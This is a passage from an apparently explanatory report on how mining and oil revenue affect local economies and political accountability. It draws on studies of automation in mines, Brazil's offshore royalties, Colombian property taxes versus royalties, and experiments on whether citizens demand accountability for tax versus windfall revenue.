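In most of these studies, mines raise incomes mainly through local jobs and purchases, and the gains fade with distance. Menon and Rodgers report similar results from sub-Saharan Africa, where districts with new large mines became brighter at night but other districts did not. Few people in a mining country can benefit in this way. According to the World Bank's *Socioeconomic Impact of Mining on Local Communities in Africa* (2015), large mines produced about 7 percent of Mali's national income in 2013 but employed less than 1 percent of its people.

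The studies also all find that money can damage local politics when it reaches officials or armed groups without first being paid to many workers as wages. They don't show that wages prevent this damage everywhere. Knutsen and colleagues found that bribery rose, perhaps partly because residents had more money for officials to take.

Household spending is an incomplete measure of how people are doing. At Obuasi, an old gold mine in Ghana, water samples collected over a year contained arsenic at more than 50 times the World Health Organization's recommended limit. Menon and Rodgers summarize research covering 44 developing countries, which finds that mines increase wealth but also raise the risk of stunted growth in children and of anemia in women who live near mines that release heavy metals.

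Very few of the studies measure bargaining power. Surveys record what people spend and whether they pay bribes, but the terms a community won are usually in contracts that no survey covers. We can infer little about those terms from higher incomes. Yanacocha's neighbors earned more because the company decided to buy from them, and it could have decided not to.

The same region shows that bargaining power can have little to do with income. When the owners of Yanacocha tried to develop a second mine nearby, the $4.8 billion Conga project, many residents feared for the lakes that supplied their water. Protests began in late 2011, five people died in clashes in July 2012, and the company eventually shelved the project. Higher incomes had not secured the residents' consent. They could stop the unbuilt mine, but their protests did not close the existing one.

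Protest counts are also an ambiguous measure of power, because people may protest when they expect to win or when nobody will listen otherwise. Christensen's work comes closest to studying bargaining itself, but it records when conflict broke out, not what the protesters obtained.

In a study from India, Menon and Rodgers report that women living near mines that employed a relatively large share of women faced fewer obstacles to getting health care and were less tolerant of domestic violence. Their husbands were also more likely to make decisions jointly with them. The type of mineral largely determined how many women a mine employed, which makes it less likely that mines simply hired women where they already had more independence. The result supports the idea that paid work gives people bargaining power, but the study measured that power within the household, not in dealings with mining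 companies.

### Mines without drivers

Automation could remove many of the jobs that produced these local gains. In *Mining a Mirage?* (2016), Cosbey, Mann, Maennling and colleagues examined how driverless trucks, trains and drills would affect countries that expected mines to provide work. They warned that drivers and machine operators, who often come from the area, would lose their jobs to a smaller number of skilled technicians, many of them in distant control rooms. Local businesses would then lose customers, and governments would lose income tax on wages. Revenue from profit taxes might rise if automation made the mine more profitable.

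Cordes, Östensson and Toledano (2016), in *Employment from Mining and Agricultural Investments*, added that job forecasts for new mines may already be inflated and that the jobs left after automation require more and more training.

The imaginary mine from earlier shows who might lose from automation. It sells $100 million of ore a year and pays $15 million in wages, and $13 million of its money stays in the district. Suppose that driverless trucks save $5 million in wages. The company spends $1 million of that on operators in the capital and $2 million on foreign software and maintenance, so its profit rises by $2 million. With a 40 percent profit tax, the government gains $800,000. If it taxes wages at 15 percent, it loses $600,000 on the net $4 million fall in wages, which leaves it with $200,000 more than before. But if half of the $5 million in lost wages had stayed in the district,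 the district's share falls from $13 million to $10.5 million.

The government could also easily lose its gain. If the company's parent charges the mine $4 million for the software instead of $2 million, the country's accounts no longer include the extra profit, and the treasury loses $600,000. Automation replaces wages, which officials can count, with license fees and services that a multinational firm can price to its own advantage.

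Mines have become more automated since then, but evidence of the effects comes mostly from company announcements and employment figures, which are much weaker than the household studies. In 2018, the Canadian oil company Suncor said driverless trucks in Alberta's oil sands would eliminate about 400 jobs overall. The mining company Rio Tinto has run its iron ore trains in Western Australia without drivers since the same year, with controllers monitoring them from Perth, around 1,500 kilometers from the mines.

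Total mining employment in Western Australia nevertheless reached record levels in the early 2020s, because companies were opening new mines and expanding old ones. Many workers had also been flying in from Perth and other cities long before automation, so the towns nearest the mines had less to lose than the example suggests. The state government also kept its main source of mining revenue, a royalty on the value of the ore, which it charges whether or not a person drives the train. Chile has protected its share through state ownership. State-owned Codelco has used driverless trucks at its Gabriela Mistral copper mine since the mine opened in 2008, and the profits belong to the public.

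Workers who remain may still have a lot of influence. At Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, about 2,400 workers went on strike for three days in August 2024, as the mining company BHP was beginning to introduce driverless trucks there. They won bonuses of about $32,000 each. They had bargaining power like that of the pump operators at K3 because the mine produced so much copper per worker.

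Poorer countries are less able to cope with the loss of mining jobs. According to *Impact of New Mining Technologies on Large-Scale and Artisanal Mining* (2021), a case study of Burkina Faso, the country went from one industrial mine in 2007 to 17 in 2019. If new mines employ fewer people, the miners they displace, who dug for gold by hand, will have even less chance of being hired.

In neighboring Mali, the Australian company Resolute Mining designed its underground gold mine at Syama to run largely with automated trucks, loaders and drills. In November 2024, the authorities detained Resolute's chief executive and two other employees, who were in the capital for tax talks. The company agreed to pay $160 million to settle the dispute. Mali's government could force a payment because the gold was in Mali, the company had already built the mine, and the police could detain its managers. The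 country's rulers had taken power in a coup and postponed the elections due in early 2024, so Malians had little control over how the government spent the money.

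## Offshore oil royalties in Brazil, a natural experiment in revenue without jobs

A mine usually brings a district jobs, customers and tax revenue at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Some towns on Brazil's coast have received large sums from oil but almost none of the work. A geographic formula set the amounts, and local politicians could not change it. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because chance or a fixed rule, rather than a researcher, decides who receives something. The case therefore offers unusually clear evidence of what local governments do with an enclave's money when few residents work for the enclave.

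### How the formula divides the money

Until the mid-1980s, Brazil's offshore royalties went only to the federal government. As the country returned to democracy, Congress passed laws in 1985 and 1986 that gave a share to the states and to the municipalities, the local governments that run most of Brazil's schools and clinics. Legislators used geography to decide which towns an offshore oilfield affected. The national statistics bureau draws lines from municipal boundaries out across the seabed. A town whose lines enclose part of an oilfield "faces" that field and counts as a producer, even if its residents have no contact with the oil industry.

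The payments became large after the Oil Law of 1997, which raised the royalty from 5 to 10 percent of the value of output, tied the payments to the world oil price and added a charge on the most productive fields. Payments to municipalities grew from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion reais in 2008, both in 2008 prices.

Suppose an offshore field produced R$1 billion of oil a year in the 2000s and the company paid R$100 million in royalties. Municipalities received 30 percent of the first R$50 million, or R$15 million. Of this, R$9 million went to producer towns along that part of the coast, R$4.5 million to their neighbors and R$1.5 million to towns with pipelines, partly according to population. The towns facing the field also received 22.5 percent of the other R$50 million, or R$11.25 million, in proportion to how much of the field lay within their offshore boundaries. A town with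 40 percent of the field got R$4.5 million from this part, regardless of how many of its residents worked in oil.

Offshore oil usually employs very few people in the Brazilian towns that receive royalties from it. The rigs stand far from the coast, and ships and helicopters supply them from a handful of large ports. Most of the support industry is in one city, Macaé. Petrobras, the state-controlled company that dominates Brazilian oil, recruits specialized crews and buys equipment in national and world markets. *Brazil's Oil Boom and its Effects on Local Economies*, a thesis chapter from the university PUC-Rio, finds that more oil off a town's coast did not change the number of firms, private-sector jobs or private payrolls there. The oil money reached the town almost entirely through the mayor's office.

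The formula gave towns a legal right to the money, so they did not have to negotiate for it or offer anything in return. The Brazilian studies therefore can't show whether a place with few oil jobs gets worse terms. The bargaining happened in the national legislature, which could change the terms. After Petrobras announced the giant Tupi field in 2007, politicians began to debate sharing royalties more widely, since the state of Rio de Janeiro and its municipalities had been receiving 43 percent of them. In 2013, a federal law required governments to spend royalties on education and health, which took away most of the mayors' discretion.

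### Missing money

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, asked what residents got from these payments. Many Brazilian municipalities have split over the years, so the economists grouped them into areas that matched the boundaries of 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries. They compared 31 coastal areas with only offshore oil to 156 with no oil, allowing for differences in state, latitude and distance from the state capital.

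They first checked that the areas had been alike before the oil. In 1970, places that would later have a lot of oil had about the same schooling, literacy, housing and electricity supply as places that would not. Output per person was slightly lower in the future oil areas.

In 2000, each extra real of oil output raised municipal revenue by about 3 cents. Royalties supplied roughly half of the increase, and the charge on very productive fields probably supplied most of the rest. Federal and state governments did not reduce their other payments to these towns, and the towns did not cut their own taxes.

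Caselli and Michaels then asked how the towns used the money. They used only the part of the difference in revenue that oil output predicts, a method called instrumental variables. Simply comparing high-revenue towns with low-revenue ones would have been misleading because prosperous towns also collect more tax. An extra R$1,000 of oil output per resident brought in about R$33 of revenue and went with about R$27 more reported spending, so towns reported spending about 82 cents of each extra real of oil revenue.

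Finally, they looked for the results in census data and administrative records.

| Area of spending | Extra spending reported per R$100 of oil revenue | What the census and records show |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | R$18 | No better housing, and a larger share of people in favelas (informal settlements) |
| Education and culture | R$14 | Somewhat more teachers and classrooms by 2005, but not in every comparison |
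| Transportation | R$13 | No more paved municipal roads, and possibly fewer |
| Health and sanitation | R$11 | No more municipal hospitals, and no clear rise in clinics |
| Payments to households | R$5 | No rise in the payments that households received |

Average household income did not measurably rise either. The poorest fifth of households gained about 10 cents for each extra real of revenue per resident. If the towns had divided the money equally, every group would have gained a full real. Caselli and Michaels used the term "missing money" for the gap between the towns' reported spending and the benefits that reached residents.

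They considered several innocent explanations. Schools and roads take time to build, but towns can hire teachers and mail payments quickly, and most of these towns had received oil revenue for years before 2000. Newcomers might have diluted the benefits, but population did not grow faster in oil areas. State and federal agencies might have withdrawn as the towns spent more, but the study counted only the teachers, clinics and roads that the municipalities provided.

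That left embezzlement as the most likely explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. Mayors of the largest oil-producing municipalities appeared more often in news reports about corruption. In March 2008, investigators accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest recipient of royalties, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In Colombia, by contrast, armed groups had stolen oil royalties. Brazilian officials may also have wasted some of the money legally.

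There are only 31 oil areas, and excluding the two with the most oil per person hardly changes the estimates but makes them far less precise. Later work with other data supports the main finding. The PUC-Rio chapter, which covers coastal municipalities from 1997 to 2008, when the payments were much larger, also found no improvement in school results and no increase in the number of clinics or hospitals.

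### Payrolls and re-election

The PUC-Rio chapter did find that the money paid for more municipal employees. An extra R$1,000 of royalties per resident was associated with about seven more employees per 1,000 residents, at a time when towns across Brazil were already hiring heavily. Almost all the new employees lacked tenure, because the law barred towns from using royalties to hire permanent staff. Only about a quarter worked in education or health, and the chapter could not establish what the others did.

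These jobs may have helped mayors stay in office. Monteiro and Ferraz (2012), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, studied 157 coastal municipalities over three elections. In 2000, the first election in which Brazilian mayors could seek a second consecutive term, an increase of one standard deviation in royalties (roughly R$270 per resident) raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, or about a third. Monteiro and Ferraz detected no such advantage in 2004 or 2008.

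The result for 2004 is weak because only 24 oil-rich towns had a mayor who was allowed to run again. The mayors' parties still gained 16 points that year. By 2008, neither the mayors nor their parties gained anything.

Monteiro and Ferraz attribute the change to what voters knew. In their model, residents see the services and jobs a town provides but not how much oil money pays for them. Suppose voters know about R$100 million of a town's revenue and expect an average mayor to turn it into R$100 million worth of services. Oil brings in another R$30 million that they don't know about. The mayor pockets R$10 million and spends the rest, so voters see R$120 million worth of services and conclude that the mayor is unusually capable. Once they learn that the town had R$130 million to spend, they see the same services as a sign of poor management.

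Several facts fit this explanation. In a 2002 survey in Campos dos Goytacazes, 58 percent of respondents did not know the word "royalties". Caselli and Michaels report that in a 2004 survey there, 66 percent underestimated how much the town received each month and only 15 percent overestimated it. Two national newspapers published about ten articles a year on municipal oil royalties until 2006, but 100 in 2008, after the Tupi discovery. In the 2008 election, royalties helped mayors less in towns that had their own television station or newspaper.

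Monteiro and Ferraz could not rule out that the electoral advantage faded because mayors had to stop hiring. In 2000, each additional municipal employee per 1,000 residents raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about 5 percentage points. By 2008, auditors in the state of Rio de Janeiro were checking municipal payrolls, and royalties led to more hiring only in towns they had not recently audited. The advantage may have faded because voters learned more, because audits limited hiring, or for both reasons.

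Losing the advantage also did not necessarily improve government. In the model, a mayor who can no longer impress voters with unexplained money has less reason to provide services and more reason to steal. Better-informed voters can remove a bad mayor, but the next one has the same incentives.

### Where mayors kept their advantage

Bhavnani and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion in their February 2026 paper. They tracked 939 municipalities, each of which received royalties at some point, over the four elections from 2000 to 2012. This kept permanent differences between municipalities from distorting the results. They expected royalties to help mayors mainly where institutions were weaker than, for example, Norway's.

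Institutional strength was measured by tax capacity, the share of local output a municipality collected in its own taxes in 2000. Where tax capacity was low (one standard deviation below average), a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with an average re-election rate of about 30 percent. Where tax capacity was high, royalties had no detectable effect. The gain was statistically significant in the roughly 60 percent of municipalities that collected less than about 4 percent of local output in taxes.

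Bhavnani and colleagues measured royalties on a logarithmic scale, so a standard deviation here represents roughly an eightyfold difference in the amount received. Doubling the royalties of a low-tax town would raise its mayor's chance of re-election by only about one percentage point. The effect matters most for towns that went from almost no oil money to a great deal.

The two studies also disagree about how royalties help mayors. Bhavnani and colleagues point to clientelism, the exchange of jobs, money or favors for political support. In low-tax towns, higher royalties were associated with higher administrative spending, slightly more municipal employees and higher turnout. In a 2010 survey, residents of low-tax towns that received more royalties were also more likely to report being offered something for their vote. The estimated increase in campaign spending by the mayor's party was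 too uncertain to add much evidence.

Monteiro and Ferraz looked for clientelism and found no support for it. A mayor who trades jobs for votes needs to be able to fire people who break the deal, but the hiring that accompanied re-election in 2000 was mostly of tenured staff. Insecure jobs increased before the 2004 election, when they did not help mayors, and did so even in towns whose mayors could not run again. But a mayor who cannot run may still want to help a successor from the same party, and mayors' parties did gain in 2004.

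Bhavnani and colleagues also find no sign that the advantage in low-tax towns faded over time. The studies cover different towns and make different comparisons. Monteiro and Ferraz compared coastal towns separately in each election, which left few towns in some comparisons. The newer study follows many more towns for longer, so it is probably the better guide to whether the advantage lasted. The learning explanation may still be right for the richest oil towns, which had the most local publicity.

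Re-election is only indirect evidence of weak accountability. Brazilian mayors often lose when they seek a second term, and those who win may do so because residents like how the town spent its money. Bhavnani and colleagues found that low-tax towns did not put more of their windfall into health or education than other towns did. The number of candidates did not fall, and the runners-up were no less educated. These checks make it less likely that mayors won on merit, but they don't show whether residents could find out where the money went or punish anyone for taking it.

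Tax capacity is an indirect measure too. Low local taxes may be a sign of weak auditors and councils, as Bhavnani and colleagues assume, but they may also weaken oversight themselves, as rentier state theory predicts. The researchers found a similar pattern when they measured institutions by counting the local councils that let residents oversee education, security and planning. Mayors had less of an advantage in towns with more of these councils, though some councils may have formed after the oil money arrived.

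### Towns that expected oil money

The formula fixed each town's share but not the amount it would receive. Between 2000 and 2017, companies announced 179 major offshore discoveries, and towns could tell from the lines on the seabed whether they would benefit. In *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, Katovich (2024) used the size of each discovery, the oil price at the time and the usual delay before production to estimate how much each town could reasonably have expected. Of the 48 municipalities that faced a new field, only 18 had received at least half the estimated amount by 2017. Some fields proved hard to develop, and in 2014 oil prices collapsed and a corruption scandal hit Petrobras.

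Katovich compared these towns with others where companies had drilled offshore without a major discovery. The table gives the differences ten years after the first announcement. "Satisfied" towns are those whose oil revenue grew by more than 40 percent of the forecast amount.

| Outcome | Satisfied towns | Disappointed towns |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per resident | Up 88% | Down 45% |
| Total spending per resident | Up 25% | Down 39% |
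| Education spending per resident | Up 37% | Down 40% |
| Health spending per resident | Up 42% | Down 30% |
| Indexes of education and health services | Down | Down |
| Formal jobs and registered firms | No gain | No gain |

The satisfied towns fit the pattern that Caselli and Michaels found with older discoveries. The towns' average oil revenue rose from R$30 to about R$2,060 per resident, and they spent more on schools and clinics, yet their services got worse compared with those in towns that had no discovery. Some of the spending may still lead to improvements later, because the indexes include outcomes that change slowly, such as infant deaths and students' progress through school.

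The losses in disappointed towns are harder to explain. These towns did not go on a spending spree after the announcements, probably because a law passed in 2000 limits municipal debt. Their tax revenue fell, and so did federal payments tied to population and student numbers. They may have been growing more slowly than the comparison towns for reasons unrelated to oil, but Katovich found that the towns' characteristics in 2000 did not predict which of them would be disappointed.

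The announcements also changed local politics before much money had arrived. They attracted less-educated candidates and more campaign donations. Mayors and other incumbents were less likely to be re-elected if oil revenue was below forecast at election time. Residents could still remove their politicians, but they seem to have punished them for oil prices and reservoirs that no mayor controlled. In the 2000 election, by Monteiro and Ferraz's account, voters had instead rewarded mayors for good luck.

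### Oil that came with work

Onshore oil affected Brazilian towns very differently from offshore oil. In *Winning the oil lottery*, Cavalcanti, Da Mata and Toscani (2019) used records of about 20,000 wells drilled between 1940 and 2000 to compare places where drillers found oil with places where they drilled and found none. They reasoned that luck largely decides whether a well succeeds. Royalties made up only about 3 percent of the budgets of oil-producing towns before the 1997 law, so the study mostly measures the effects of oil through jobs and purchases.

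Over a period of up to 60 years, places with substantial discoveries had about 30 percent higher output per person than places where the wells were dry. Part of the difference was the oil itself, but services grew as well. Well-paid oil workers spent money in town, and local people left subsistence farming for formal jobs in shops and other services. The urban share of the population rose by about 4 percentage points.

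Onshore discoveries account for all of these gains, and offshore discoveries had no detectable effect. The comparison somewhat favors oil on land, because Brazil's first offshore discovery came in 1968, 27 years after its first successful onshore well. But this head start probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the later studies also found no growth in private jobs or firms in towns that faced offshore fields.

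None of these studies compares towns that received the same royalties but had different numbers of oil workers, which would be the best way to learn whether local jobs make officials more careful with the money. The nearest evidence comes from a 2009 version of Caselli and Michaels's paper, which included municipalities with onshore oil. The main results largely held there too, so royalties seem to have gone missing even where the oil industry had a local presence. This evidence is weaker than the offshore comparison, because wells on land affect a town in many ways besides its budget. Still, it suggests that nearby oil workers did not by themselves make officials spend royalties well.

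## Whether citizens demand less when government does not tax them

Oil towns in Brazil got little for their royalties, but they might have wasted tax money just as badly. Rentier-state theory predicts that they would have wasted less tax money, because people who pay for a government should watch it more closely. Testing the theory requires comparing tax revenue with other revenue in the same places and checking whether citizens or officials behave differently.

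### Equal sums of tax and oil money in Colombia

*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) makes this comparison for 969 Colombian municipalities from 2005 to 2011. The municipalities share responsibility for schools, health care and water with larger regional governments. They collect a property tax, and those that produce or ship oil also receive royalties under a fixed formula.

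Municipalities that collect more tax may simply be better run, so Martínez needed tax increases that had little to do with local competence. The national geography institute's property revaluations provided them, raising a municipality's property tax revenue by about 25 percent. The law requires a revaluation every five years, but municipalities waited more than eleven on average, and the institute mostly decided which municipality to revalue next. Martínez compared the timing of revaluations with thirty local characteristics, including crime, election results and other revenue. Only the number of parties running for the council was clearly linked to the timing.

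For oil, Martínez used changes in the world price, which Colombia exports too little to influence. Dube and Vargas did the same in their study of Colombia's civil war.

The law gave royalties an advantage in this comparison because towns had to spend at least 75 percent of them on education, health and water until they met national targets, but could spend most of their property tax as they chose. The table shows the estimated effects of an extra 10,000 pesos per resident, about $4 in 2004.

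| Outcome | From property tax | From oil royalties |
|---|---|---|
| School enrollment | Up 1.4% | No clear effect |
| Water quality index | 14% better | No clear effect |
| Schools in the municipality | 1.4 more | 0.007 more |
| Chance that the mayor faces prosecution for misconduct | Probably lower | Up 1 percentage point |
| Chance of a demonstration about public services | Up 1 point, but uncertain | Slightly down, but uncertain |

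Neither local tax revenue nor natural resource rents measurably reduced infant mortality. The finding that tax revenue lowers the chance of prosecution was too imprecise to rely on in the 2016 draft, but it is firmer in the published version, Martinez (2025), *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance*.

Towns spent both tax revenue and oil royalties mostly on construction, so the difference lies in what they got for the money. Martínez collected 1,381 disciplinary cases brought by a national watchdog agency, which can remove officials and bar them from public office. The mayor of Yopal, an oil town, had provided spa treatments for city hall staff. In Arauca, officials gave royalties to an informal firm to manage and lost $5 million when it went bankrupt. About 19 percent of mayors faced prosecution, so the one-point increase linked to an extra 10,000 pesos of royalties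 per resident is small. But in 2008, when the oil price peaked, the average oil town received 100,000 pesos more per resident than in 2005, which would add about ten points if the effect grows in proportion.

Martínez's best evidence that oil towns don't simply have worse governments is that property revaluations improved services there too, so their officials could use money well when it came from residents. Guerrilla activity also rose with the oil price, but royalties did almost nothing for services even in the roughly one-third of oil towns with no guerrilla activity.

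The evidence that residents demanded more is much weaker. The increase in demonstrations is large compared with the usual probability of 2.8 percent, but it could be due to chance. Colombian mayors could not seek re-election, so voters could not directly punish a bad one. Officials may have taken more care with tax money because residents complained more, because property owners had the time and connections to make trouble, or because auditors could follow the money more easily.

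Martínez suggests two ways that taxes could make residents more demanding. People can see from a higher property tax bill that the town has more money, but to learn that oil revenue has risen, they would have to follow output, the world price, the exchange rate and the royalty rate. Alternatively, residents might know about both kinds of money but mind more about losing their own. The Colombian data can't separate these explanations.

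### Whether royalties replace local taxes

Rentier-state theory also assumes that officials with oil money stop making an effort to tax. A 2012 reform in Colombia provided a test of this by spreading royalties across the whole country. The share of royalties going directly to producing regions fell from 80 to 28 percent, and poor municipalities without oil, gas or coal gained the most.

Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter (2025), in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, followed 1,095 municipalities from 2005 to 2017. They estimate that each extra peso of royalties reduced local tax revenue by 82 cents, mostly through lower business taxes. In the poor municipalities that gained the most royalties, taxes fell by about as much as royalties rose, so their total budgets did not grow. Municipalities that lost royalties collected about 78 cents more in tax for each peso lost.

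The averages in the same paper suggest a smaller effect. After the reform, royalties rose by about 102,000 pesos per resident in municipalities without oil, gas or coal, and by 49,000 in producing ones. Tax revenue rose by 82,000 pesos in the non-producing municipalities and 105,000 in the producing ones. The non-producing municipalities therefore gained 53,000 pesos more in royalties and 23,000 less in taxes, or about 43 cents less in taxes for each extra peso of royalties. This comparison ignores other differences between the two groups, but it shows that the new money slowed the growth of local taxes without reversing it.

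Ome, Giles Alvarez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Effectiveness of Natural Resources Funds* that royalties did not change municipal tax revenue in an earlier period, from 2000 to 2010. The Brazilian oil towns did not cut their taxes either. One possible explanation for the difference is that officials have more reason to give up an unpopular tax when they expect the replacement to last. Royalties in the 2000s rose mainly because of the oil price, which could fall again, while the 2012 reform promised poor towns a lasting income.

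Administrative ability also matters for tax collection. Collazos-Ortiz and Schakel (2024), in *Avoiding a natural resource curse*, studied 1,078 municipalities and found that, among those that produce natural resources, the ones with more efficient administrations made a greater effort to collect taxes. Some towns that lose an outside source of money may therefore lack the staff to replace it with taxes.

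### A budget campaign in Indonesia

Tax and oil money differ in many ways, so several researchers have used experiments to isolate how people react to the source of government money. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, ran one in Blora, a district of Java with oil and gas. Money from outside the district paid for most local government there, as it did across Indonesia, where central government transfers covered more than 80 percent of district spending on average.

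In 2010, in the three months before an election for district head, canvassers from Indonesian campaign groups used printed boards to explain the district budget to 1,863 randomly selected adults in 93 villages. Some participants, chosen at random, heard a version that made taxes seem a larger share of the budget, while others heard one that made windfalls seem larger. Paler also randomly chose who learned how the government had spent its money, including money it had misused, and who got unrelated information. Participants could then send a postcard giving their view of the district head.

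The tax version raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by five percentage points, and the share who used the postcard to express dissatisfaction by six. It did not lead more people to send a postcard. Paler attributes the effects to participants' stronger sense that the budget belonged to them and mattered to their daily lives.

The spending information had a larger effect on opinions. It raised by 44 percentage points the share of people who thought the government had performed worse than they had believed, with a similar effect in both groups. Learning of misuse also prompted at least as much action among people told that the money came from windfalls as in the other group. This counts against the idea that people who don't pay for a government won't care if they learn it has wasted money.

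Paler published the main results in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). According to the paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, other researchers reproduced seven of eight claims using Paler's data and code. This confirms most of the calculations, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere would react the same way.

Nobody in Blora paid any extra tax for the experiment, so its effects come from thinking about taxes. Paying one might provoke a stronger reaction, since psychologists have found that people mind losing a dollar they have more than missing out on a dollar they never received. *Accountability and taxation*, a report on a laboratory experiment, finds that taxation increased the demand for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it before it was taxed.

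If holding the money matters, people may react less to income tax that their employer deducts from their earnings before they are paid than to a property tax bill they pay once a year. This may be one reason the property tax had such strong effects in Colombia, and those results may not carry over to taxes on wages or sales.

### Equal demands in Ghana and Uganda

de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, tested the same idea on large, representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. The researchers ran an identical experiment in each country, comparing how people responded to money from taxes, oil and foreign aid. They looked at whether people would take action to monitor government spending, as well as at their opinions. The results appeared the following year as *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019). Roughly half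 of the participants were willing to act, and they demanded no more accountability for taxes than for oil or aid.

The article offers two reasons. First, much of the tax that Ghanaians and Ugandans pay is value-added tax, which is included in the price of goods, so shoppers may not know they are paying it. Second, people in both countries felt strongly that all public money was theirs, including the oil revenue, so they had as much reason to be angry about stolen oil money as about stolen taxes.

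Hidden taxes make people care less about tax money, while a sense of ownership makes them care more about oil and aid. Half of the participants were willing to act, so ownership probably played a large part. But like Paler's campaign, the experiments varied what people heard about public money without charging anyone a new tax.

### Tax collectors at the door in Congo

The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a real tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door, in neighborhoods chosen at random from the city's 356, to register properties and ask for property tax. For most residents, this was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax. In a 2020 article, Weigel reported that 11.6 percent of owners in the visited neighborhoods paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

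Residents could then attend a town hall meeting with the government or hand in an evaluation of its work. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in time and travel. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the visited neighborhoods, an increase of nearly a third.

If only those who paid the tax had become more active, more than four in ten of them would have had to start participating because of it. It seems likelier that some people who paid nothing also responded to the collector's visit. Residents of these neighborhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue and a greater duty to provide services. For many, the visit may have been the first evidence that the provincial government was able to act at all.

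Weigel's study in Kananga provides the strongest experimental evidence that taxation makes people more politically active, because the tax was real and participating took effort. But it compared taxation with almost no taxation, not with government funded by oil, and it measured residents' demands rather than whether the government met them. A government that already taxes nearly everyone can't expect the same response from one more tax.

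### Telling people about Mozambique's gas

An experiment in northern Mozambique involved no tax. Companies had found huge gas fields off the coast of Cabo Delgado, one of the country's poorest provinces, and many residents knew little about the discovery or the revenue it was supposed to bring. The economists Alex Armand, Alexander Coutts, Pedro Vicente and Inês Vilela randomly divided 206 communities into groups. In some communities, only the local leader received information about the gas. In others the whole community did, and some of these also held meetings to discuss how to use the money. The rest received no information.

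The results, also published in 2020, depended on who had the information. Where only leaders knew, they were more likely to seek personal gain and keep benefits for themselves and their circle. Where residents knew and took part in discussions, they became more active in local affairs and violence fell. The researchers measured these outcomes with surveys, activities in which people made decisions about real money, and records of violent events.

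The gas revenue was still years away, so the experiment measured reactions to promised income. An armed insurgency began in Cabo Delgado in 2017, which makes it hard to generalize from the result on violence. But people there who had not paid for the government through taxes took an interest in its expected income once they heard about it and had a place to discuss it. Colombians in areas with high royalties had no tax bill or meeting through which to learn that the amount had risen.

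### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much the researchers asked of people. In Ghana, Uganda and Blora, participants had just talked with someone about public money and could respond with little effort. Many people will then say that the government should account for its spending, whatever the source of the money. The source may matter only when people have to give up a day's income to attend a meeting, as in Kananga.

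The experiments also gave everyone information about oil revenue that they might not have found for themselves, which removed one of the main reasons they might neglect it. People in Ghana and Uganda could therefore make equal demands in the experiments but pay very unequal attention in ordinary life. Paler's results are consistent with this. People who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget, but people who thought about windfalls reacted just as strongly once they learned how officials had misused the budget.

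Officials can respond to taxation even if most citizens' attitudes don't change. A mayor who raises property taxes has to worry about a few hundred landowners, some of whom know the council members personally. Their anger would barely show up in a national survey, but the mayor would notice it. This could explain why Martínez found large differences in services but only faint signs of greater public protest.

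### Oil and democracy across countries

The oldest evidence for rentier-state theory comes from comparing countries. A 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross covered 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and several other differences. Ross offered rentier-state theory as one explanation.

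Bhavnani and colleagues explain two ways a comparison like this can go wrong. First, dictatorship may cause the oil revenue, because politicians choose how much oil to produce and a dictator who needs to pay soldiers may pump as fast as possible. Second, something else may cause both. For example, a country with a history of weak courts may attract few other industries and also be prone to dictatorship.

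Measuring oil as a share of the economy makes this worse. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year. One has a $200 billion economy, and the other, after decades of bad government, has a $50 billion economy. Oil is 5 percent of the first economy and 20 percent of the second. The second country is less democratic and looks more dependent on oil, but bad government produced the difference in dependence, since both countries export the same amount.

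Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid these problems by following each country over time, in some cases back into the nineteenth century. If oil causes dictatorship, growing reliance on oil should leave a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. In 2011, they reported that this did not happen in the long run and, if anything, the reverse was true.

Three years later, Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross argued that a change was not visible in the older data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. After a wave of nationalizations, governments collected far more of the profit. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely from about 1980 on. If they are right, oil helped dictators only after it stopped being an enclave that sent most of its profits abroad. This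 fits the earlier point that accountability can weaken when a government collects more from an enclave.

Choosing 1980 as the dividing line after looking at the data makes it easier to find an effect of oil, and much else changed around that year. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner, who reviewed the literature in 2021, found that the effect appears mainly in the Middle East, which leaves few countries to learn from. Several Gulf states had ruling families, foreign military protection and enormous oil revenue per person at the same time, so it is hard to tell statistically which of these kept their rulers in power.

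Researchers agree even less about countries that are already democratic. According to Bhavnani and colleagues, some studies find that resource wealth makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and others find that politicians enrich themselves. Their results from Brazil suggest that differences in the strength of institutions explain some of the disagreement.

Even a proven link between oil and dictatorship would not show that untaxed people demand less. A ruler with oil money can hire more police and buy off rivals, and so stay in power even if citizens are as angry as people elsewhere. Citizens may also judge taxes by what they get for them. Paler cites a later study by Ross, which found that countries were more likely to become democratic when taxes rose relative to government services, but not when taxes rose alone. A household that pays $500 and gets $500 worth of schools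 and clinics may be calmer than one that pays $300 and gets $100 worth.

### How much the source of the money matters

The best evidence that the source of revenue matters comes from Colombia, where Martínez compared equal sums under the same laws and found that the effect on services was at least ten times larger for property tax than for non-tax revenue. Apathy among untaxed citizens is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In experiments in Ghana and Uganda, people cared equally about both kinds of money, and in Blora, Indonesia, the difference was only five or six percentage points.

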